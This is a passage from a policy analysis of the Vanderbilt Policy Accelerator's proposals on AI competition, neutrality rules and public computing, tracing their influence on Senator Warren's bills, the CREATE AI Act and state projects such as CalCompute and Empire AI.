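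A more basic problem is that the draft defines a foundation model as almost any software component that uses AI to turn inputs into outputs, and it sets no minimum size. A small company selling a fraud detector would have to follow the same rules as OpenAI. Congress could fix this with a narrower definition or a revenue threshold.

Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the law, mentioning the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a new digital regulator, state attorneys general and private lawsuits. They prefer a statute to an FTC rule because companies would certainly challenge the rule in court. The history of net neutrality rules, which bar broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful internet traffic, supports that preference. The FCC adopted and repealed such rules several times, and in 2025 a federal appeals court rejected their legal basis. California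 has its own net neutrality law, so Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that states might also act on AI.

In May 2026 Ramzanali restated the case with Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant providers. Wheeler had published his own article on openness in AI eight days before VPA released *AI Neutrality*, so his interest in the subject did not depend on VPA.

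### Warren's speech and the crash paper

On 22 April 2026, less than four weeks after *After the AI Crash* appeared, Warren spoke at a VPA event called The Looming AI Crisis. Her prepared text, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event Highlighting Economic and Financial Risks* (2026), has much in common with the paper.

| Subject | Ramzanali, March 2026 | Warren, April 2026 |
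|---|---|---|
| Preparing reforms | Before a crash | Before a crash |
| Bailouts | None for AI companies; any relief should bring public benefits, such as government shareholdings | None that leave families to pay |
| New digital regulator | For privacy, competition and transparency | For antitrust, consumer protection and data privacy |
| Finance | Disclose data-centre debt; ban suppliers' investments in customers if they help cause a crash | Restore "simple structural guardrails" against Wall Street debt |
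| Ownership within AI | Separate AI developers from data centres, chips and cloud services | – |
| Annual revenue the industry needs | $650 billion or $2 trillion, by two estimates | Roughly $2 trillion by 2030 |
| Size of the bubble | 17 times the dot-com bubble and four times the housing bubble | The same |

The shared figures are weak evidence that Warren's staff used the paper, because both revenue estimates came from outside analysts and the press had reported the comparison with earlier bubbles in October 2025. Ramzanali described the comparison as the result of one economic measure, a qualification that Warren left out.

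Warren also had her own reasons to want reforms ready in advance. She told the audience that Congress could create the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau after 2008 only because she and others had developed the idea before the crash. In January 2026 she had written to the Treasury secretary about AI companies' debts and to OpenAI about a possible bailout. Ramzanali cites both letters, so he drew partly on Warren for these points.

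The proposal for a digital regulator is even older. In July 2023 Warren and Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, more than two months before VPA published anything on AI. The bill would create a digital regulator and bar dominant platforms from creating conflicts of interest. Ramzanali thinks it would probably apply to Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet as owners of cloud companies.

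The proposal that Warren left out, separating AI developers from their infrastructure, is the one most closely associated with VPA. She doesn't necessarily oppose it, since she proposed separation for online platforms in 2019 and has sponsored bills to bring back the original Glass-Steagall Act for banks.

### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

On 10 June 2026 Warren and Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a bill on AI debt. The U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) would require the Office of Financial Research, a part of the Treasury that studies financial risk, to compel disclosure of how companies finance AI, pass the data to Congress and recommend ways to reduce the risks. Banks, insurers and investment funds would have to report their exposure to companies that supply AI hardware and buildings, according to *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble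 Transparency Act* (2026) by AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds and private lenders.

Ramzanali had explained why this information is hard to find. Meta is financing a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana through a separate company it set up with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. That company borrows against Meta's promise to use the building, and the debt stays off Meta's accounts. Technology companies have at least $120 billion of debt in similar arrangements, and some of the lenders' money comes from pension funds and insurers.

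He wanted Congress to require public disclosure of all data-centre financing and to ban some hidden debt, whereas the bill would only collect data. The bill addresses the same problem as the paper, but Warren had already raised it in January, and VPA is not among the endorsers AIMA reports. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Warren repeated that taxpayers should not pay for a crash caused by AI debt, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

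As of early December 2026, no member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to separate AI developers from their data centres, or a neutrality bill written for AI models. A few broader bills would impose similar rules. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would ban self-preferencing by the largest platforms, and Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably cover AI models. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, from which Ramzanali adapted his cloud bill, would bar large platforms from owning businesses that create a conflict of interest. Lawmakers introduced both bills in 2021, but Congress did not pass them.

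### Testimony and Republican contacts

Ramzanali has at least had chances to persuade lawmakers directly. He testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 4 June 2025 and gave it a diagram of the AI tech stack, which VPA reused in later papers. In separate testimony on semiconductors, he said he spoke for himself and not for VPA.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, Vanderbilt's home state, spoke at the same VPA event as Warren. She called for a single federal AI rulebook to give companies and universities certainty. In the remarks that Vanderbilt Law School quotes, she does not endorse separation or neutrality. Depending on its terms, a federal rulebook could prevent the state neutrality laws that Ramzanali and Rajan suggest.

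Joel Thayer, a conservative who seems to have influenced VPA on this subject, is a stronger link to the right. In 2021, before becoming a VPA fellow, he proposed "stack neutrality" for large technology companies in the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative publication. Ramzanali and Rajan cite that article and thank him for comments.

### The case against the two rules

Critics such as the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group sceptical of most new regulation of technology companies, think it is too early to intervene in AI markets. VPA replies that Congress should act before unfair conduct becomes common, and Ramzanali adds that laws written in a crisis tend to be hasty and weak. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after which the largest banks grew larger. But he concedes part of the critics' point by calling the market for models and applications too changeable to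 split.

VPA had already conceded in 2023 that separation can destroy efficiencies. Google, for example, can design its chips, data centres and models to suit one another, while separate companies would have to arrange this by contract. Ramzanali answers that the separated companies could still do business together. He also argues that shareholders might gain, since investors often value a conglomerate at less than its parts and some customers avoid a competitor's cloud. Business experts have made that argument about Amazon since at least 2018, yet Amazon has kept its cloud business. Its managers must see some advantage in keeping it, though that advantage could as easily be market power as efficiency.

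Ramzanali has not always put separation first. The summary of a Ramzanali talk in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* lists interoperability and nondiscrimination rules for the cloud, then separation "if necessary".

Competition between model developers is a harder problem for the neutrality proposal, because a start-up that one provider treats badly can go to another. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023 and 27 percent two years later, when Anthropic led with 40 percent. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has great power for a short time and uses it to build a lasting advantage. But in the figures they cite, OpenAI did not keep its early lead.

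Those figures are not very reliable either. Ramzanali and Rajan put business spending on access to models at $37 billion in 2025. Anthropic's 40 percent share of that would be almost $15 billion, but Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* puts the company's total revenue for that year at $4 billion.

Start-ups can also use open-weight models, which developers can download and run themselves. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that these models help competition and that their makers have little technical ability to discriminate between users, but they repeat VPA's earlier answer that a licence can leave the maker some control. The gap in quality has become small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best closed models. The Windsurf case suggests that even a small gap can matter, because some customers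 left when they lost access to Claude, although other models were available.

The financial argument for separation quickly became outdated. Ramzanali reported 2025 revenues of $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic, and wrote that Anthropic expected no profit before 2029. A footnote added that both had since reached an annual rate of $19 billion. Anthropic then took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That equals Ramzanali's 2025 total for both companies. Anthropic also made an operating profit in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third.

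At that pace Anthropic would earn $68 billion a year, about a tenth of the lower estimate of what the whole industry needs. Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing. A crash is still possible, but Warren's statement that the industry earned only 1 percent of what it needs is out of date. Higher revenue does not weaken the argument for neutrality, because Anthropic and OpenAI still compete with companies that depend on their models.

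## Public AI in Congress, the states and advocacy groups

Besides separation and neutrality rules for private companies, VPA wants government to own some of the computing power that AI developers need. This proposal is closer to being carried out than the others. New York has a publicly funded cluster of AI computers, California has a law to plan one, and a House committee has approved a national programme. But most of these projects began without VPA, and few meet its definition of a public option.

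### How a public cloud would work

VPA wants the government to own data centres and run them itself. Researchers and AI developers would rent time on the machines at a set price, much as they now rent it from Amazon. Sitaraman and Narechania wrote in 2023 that the price should be affordable, but they gave no figure and did not say whether it should cover the full cost. If it did, it might be no lower than Amazon's, and setting it below cost would require a permanent subsidy.

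The public cloud is also supposed to put competitive pressure on private providers. If Amazon raised its prices, customers could move to the public cloud, and Amazon would have to respond or lose them. Customers could also leave the public cloud if its service was poor. But the public cloud can compete with Amazon only if it accepts commercial customers and has enough spare capacity for them. A cluster reserved for university researchers would give Amazon little reason to change what it charges start-ups.

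In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (September 2024), Pascal, who spent seven years at the White House, and Sitaraman describe a weaker form of discipline on contractors that needs no commercial customers. If agencies could do AI work themselves, contractors would have to offer them better terms. Pascal and Sitaraman also worry about dependence on a few companies, citing Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite network that Ukraine used in its war with Russia. They add that government needs its own advanced models to do serious safety research, which companies underfund.

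Running the machines would require expert staff, some of whom could come from the US Artificial Intelligence Service that VPA proposed in 2023. Sitaraman and Eyre (2023) wanted the president to create the service by executive order, without waiting for Congress.

Data could be public too. Government might keep its own data, such as weather records, under public control and organise it for researchers and approved businesses. It could also build a collection to compete with private ones, which Sitaraman and Narechania admit would be difficult and costly. China has gone furthest in this direction, with troubling results. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) cites research on Chinese companies that received surveillance data to build tools for the state and then developed commercial products faster.

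### Two ways to get the hardware

In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Joel Dodge (2024) proposed a way to start a public cloud without a new law. The 1950 act lets the president secure supplies for national defence. The president would declare AI chips essential to defence, find that the market would not supply enough of them, and buy them. Another part of the act would put the government's order ahead of other customers' orders. The Biden administration used that power during the 2022 baby formula shortage.

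The plan's main weakness is funding. Purchases above $50 million need approval from Congress. Dodge priced Nvidia's H100 chip at up to $30,000, and at that price $50 million would buy fewer than 1,700. The president can waive the limit by finding that a shortage would severely impair national defence. Even then, the fund that pays for such purchases can hold only $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation. At $30,000 each, that would buy 25,000 chips and leave nothing for buildings or electricity. Dodge cites an estimate that Microsoft needed 20,000 eight-chip units, or 160,000 chips, to put ChatGPT into its search engine.

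Dodge accepted that the cloud might serve mainly government users at first and open to others later. Biden left office less than four months after the paper appeared and issued no order to create the cloud.

In March 2026, Ramzanali suggested that governments could buy computing hardware more cheaply if AI investment collapsed. Some smaller cloud companies and the separate companies that own data centres might then go bankrupt, and courts might auction their buildings and chips. Congress could authorise the national laboratories and state computing projects to buy them. He warned public buyers not to bid against one another, because that would push up the price.

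### Four kinds of public AI

Sitaraman and Parek studied eight countries and the European Union. They define public AI as any government effort to develop part of the AI tech stack, which covers much more than a public option. They found four approaches, and many governments use more than one.

| Approach | How it works | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Government gets computing power or models from private companies, or subsidises them | NAIRR pilot, IndiaAI | Dependence on the companies |
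| Networked collaboration | Government funds universities and research institutes, which make most technical decisions | Canada, New York's Empire AI | Mostly limited to research |
| State-corporate fusion | The state invests in companies or has close ties to them | China, United Arab Emirates | Public and private interests are hard to separate |
| Public option | Government pays for the service and runs it | Japan's ABCI computing system, the US model AuroraGPT | Needs lasting investment and skilled staff |

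ABCI is closest to what VPA proposed in 2023, because companies can use it as well as researchers, but it is small compared with private clouds. AuroraGPT, Argonne National Laboratory's model for scientists, was still in training when the paper appeared.

A public cloud still depends on other companies for its chips, which in most cases Nvidia designs. The designers of Dawn, a British research supercomputer, chose Intel chips partly because Nvidia's software would have made it hard to switch later. Sitaraman and Parek thought it too early to tell whether this choice would hurt Dawn's performance.

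### NAIRR and the CREATE AI Act

VPA judges a programme by whether it uses public money to build public machines or to rent cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It applies this test mainly to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, data and training. In January 2023, a federal task force published a plan for NAIRR that recommended at least one large supercomputer for machine learning but also allowed commercial clouds. Sitaraman and Narechania complained that it was unclear who would run the supercomputer.

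The National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024, which Axios (2024) reported would last two years. Sitaraman and Pascal called it "not truly public" because it relied on contributions from the leading AI companies. Sitaraman and Parek classed it as outsourced and described its resources as mainly private donations. But by their own count, private companies provided only 16 of the 36 types of resource on offer in November 2024, and federal agencies also provided computing power. The count doesn't show who supplied most of the computing, which could still have come from those 16 private services, but "mixed", as Ramzanali described the pilot in 2026, is a fairer description than "outsourced".

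The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR permanent. Its 2023 version provided for "a mix of computational resources", including on-premises machines and "public cloud providers". The term "public cloud" is confusing because the computing industry uses it for a commercial service open to any customer, while VPA uses it for a cloud that government owns. Sitaraman and Narechania thought the mention of on-premises machines probably required some computing outside the big clouds, but feared that officials could read the bill as permission to contract with Amazon and its rivals.

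The 2025 version still offers a mix. Both versions would allow public machines, but neither guarantees that government will build anything, so neither passes VPA's test or fails it outright. The result would depend on how much Congress spent and how the National Science Foundation used the money. Dodge notes that the 2023 bill provided no money for chips.

VPA did not originate the bill. Anna Eshoo, Ramzanali's former employer in Congress, announced the House version in July 2023, before VPA published anything on AI. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024, but it did not become law. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot* (2025), members reintroduced the bill in March 2025, and it is meant to serve academics, nonprofits and small businesses, among others.

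The committee took up the new version on 25 June 2026 and sent it to the full House, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025). One amendment requires NAIRR's resources to be interoperable, an aim that VPA shares. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, among the bill's supporters. The association's members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which evidently don't see the bill as much of a threat.

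### California and New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI that also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster. A month earlier, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had proposed Empire AI, a cluster for the state's universities. Sitaraman and Natalie Foster, president of Economic Security Project, praised both clusters in Politico's *How States Can Keep Big Tech from Dominating AI* (2024). They called the projects public options but warned that each would need far more money. They wrote that CalCompute might eventually add "a little competition" to the cloud market.

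Their article came too late to have inspired either proposal. VPA's October 2023 brief could have influenced SB 1047, however, and the best evidence is a part of the bill unrelated to CalCompute. Wiener's early text required cloud companies and model developers to publish a "transparent, uniform, publicly available price schedule". Four months earlier, Sitaraman and Narechania had asked for "transparent, uniform, publicly available prices" from cloud companies. The shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, though both texts could have taken it from an older utility rule.

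VPA could also plausibly have influenced SB 1047 through Economic Security Project, which had launched VPA's AI proposals jointly with Sitaraman the previous October. Economic Security Project's Californian affiliate co-sponsored the bill, which in California means that it helped to develop the bill and campaign for it. The other sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group. The bill does not credit VPA, but bills seldom name their sources.

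Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after opposition that had little to do with CalCompute. In December a state efficiency commission recommended a public computing centre. Foster argued for one the next month in *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025) and credited Sitaraman with "providing the expertise on public options for AI". The acknowledgment is direct, but comes from a co-author and close partner.

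Wiener put CalCompute into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 without the earlier pricing rule. Economic Security Project's *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians* (2026) states that SB 53 "created" CalCompute and describes it as giving agencies, researchers and small businesses access to AI. This is premature, because the law sets up a group to design the cluster and report to legislators by 1 January 2027, and even this work depends on separate funding. In October 2025, Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) described CalCompute as an effort to look into building a cluster.

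New York moved faster, and the first machines of its Empire AI project started running in October 2024. The project is based at the University at Buffalo, where hydroelectric power is available. It began with $275 million from the state and $125 million from universities and private partners, and Hochul announced another $90 million in February 2025. The total of $490 million is less than 0.1 percent of what the five largest data-centre companies planned to spend in 2026.

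Empire AI serves only its member institutions, so Sitaraman and Parek classed it as networked collaboration in 2025. Sitaraman had called it a public option a year earlier, but the later label is more accurate. CalCompute would probably also count as networked collaboration if the University of California hosted it for researchers, though it could become a public option if small businesses could rent time on it.

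### Who influenced whom among the advocates

Economic Security Project has the closest ties to VPA. The two held a conference with the Mozilla Foundation that led to *The Global Rise of Public AI*, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave financial support. Economic Security Project's *Public Options* summarises the paper for the group's readers.

On NAIRR, VPA seems to have followed the AI Now Institute. In a 2021 comment, two years before VPA's first AI paper, Amba Kak and colleagues warned that buying researchers time on commercial clouds would strengthen the largest companies. Ramzanali cites that comment, and Sitaraman and Pascal cite a later article by Kak for the same criticism. All three thank Kak for suggestions. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) is more sceptical than VPA about government spending on AI. It warns that claims about the public good "must be scrutinized",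 because national AI policies often promote the industry.

In 2023, four months before VPA's brief, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called for publicly built AI models in *Foreign Policy*. Sitaraman's own article in *The New York Times* appeared earlier, in 2019. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* cites Sitaraman and Alstott's *The Public Option*. This is evidence of influence from work Sitaraman did before VPA existed.

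Mozilla published a paper on public AI on 30 September 2024, a day after VPA's national security paper, so neither is likely to have copied the other. Mozilla counted some private projects as public AI if they served the public, whereas VPA counts only government projects.

The links with two other groups are weaker. The Open Markets Institute cited its own research in supporting the Warren–Schmitt bill on Pentagon contracts, in *Open Markets makes statement on reintroduction of Protecting AI and Cloud Competition*. Ramzanali thanks J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, for comments on *After the AI Crash*. That suggests Branch read a draft or discussed the paper with him, but not that Public Citizen adopted its proposals.

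Outside the United States, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites Sitaraman and Parek's paper. This suggests that people read the paper, but it doesn't show that any government acted on it.

### A moratorium and public shareholdings

Some progressives want less AI infrastructure, whoever owns it. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centres. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (VPA) has preferred to reduce the harm data centres cause. A January 2026 paper by Matthew McHale and Hannah Wiseman, listed in VPA's *Project on Public Options and Governance*, gives nine ways to protect households from higher electricity bills and keep the grid reliable.

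A moratorium that didn't exempt public projects would hinder a public cloud that needed new buildings. It would conflict less with Ramzanali's plan to buy existing data centres.

Another idea is for the public to own shares in AI companies. Ramzanali accepts this as a possible condition of financial relief after a crash. Shares would bring in money if the companies did well, but would not give researchers computing time. They could also give the government conflicting interests, because it would gain as a shareholder when Microsoft charged more for computing, while using its public cloud to try to push that price down. Sitaraman and Parek describe a similar confusion of interests in China and the United Arab Emirates.

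### Cost, old chips and government competence

Glenn Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing, wrote the most detailed criticism of VPA's plan. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, his notes on Sitaraman and Pascal's paper, he rejects their hope of hiring "more affordable mission-driven staff". Leading AI companies pay their experts far more than government does, and any experts government trained could leave for those companies. He also thinks copying the companies' data centres and models would cost too much even for the federal government.

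Sitaraman and Pascal reply that public AI would add to private investment and concentrate on work that companies neglect. They cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the early internet as evidence that government can build difficult technology, and they regard the need to hire experts as a benefit. These examples show that government can succeed when it spends heavily on an urgent goal. They are weaker evidence that it can match private pay for AI experts, because the Apollo programme did not have to compete with salaries like those at OpenAI.

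Lockwood's better argument is that the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation already run successful supercomputing programmes with private contractors. This weakens VPA's case against contracting out, but it also shows that public computing can work. Contractors manage most of the national laboratories, including Argonne, and VPA counts Argonne's AuroraGPT as a public option. Ramzanali's 2026 plan relies on the same laboratories. He and Lockwood may therefore disagree more about how much public computing to build than about who should operate it.

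Old hardware is a particular problem for Ramzanali's plan because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. He reports doubts about whether companies' accounts reflect this. India's national computing programme gives work first to the lowest bidders, and critics complain that this rewards companies for offering chips near the end of their useful lives. Older chips can still be valuable, since DeepSeek trained strong models on them, and the buildings and power connections last longer than the chips. But a crash that made data centres cheap would probably make renting computing power cheap too, so government would be buying when researchers least needed an alternative to Amazon.

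The journalist Ezra Klein suggested a public AI model to compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In response, the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* objected that government cannot keep pace with technology companies. This objection is strong against a public rival to ChatGPT, which would need constant and expensive updates, but weaker against a research cluster, which can be useful without being the newest or largest.

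The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, has criticised a populist coalition of left and right. VPA's mix of progressive and conservative advisers fits that description fairly well. But support for public computing extends beyond such a coalition. The CREATE AI Act has backing from both parties and the technology industry's trade association, probably because, unlike VPA's plan, it would let the big cloud companies supply much of the computing.
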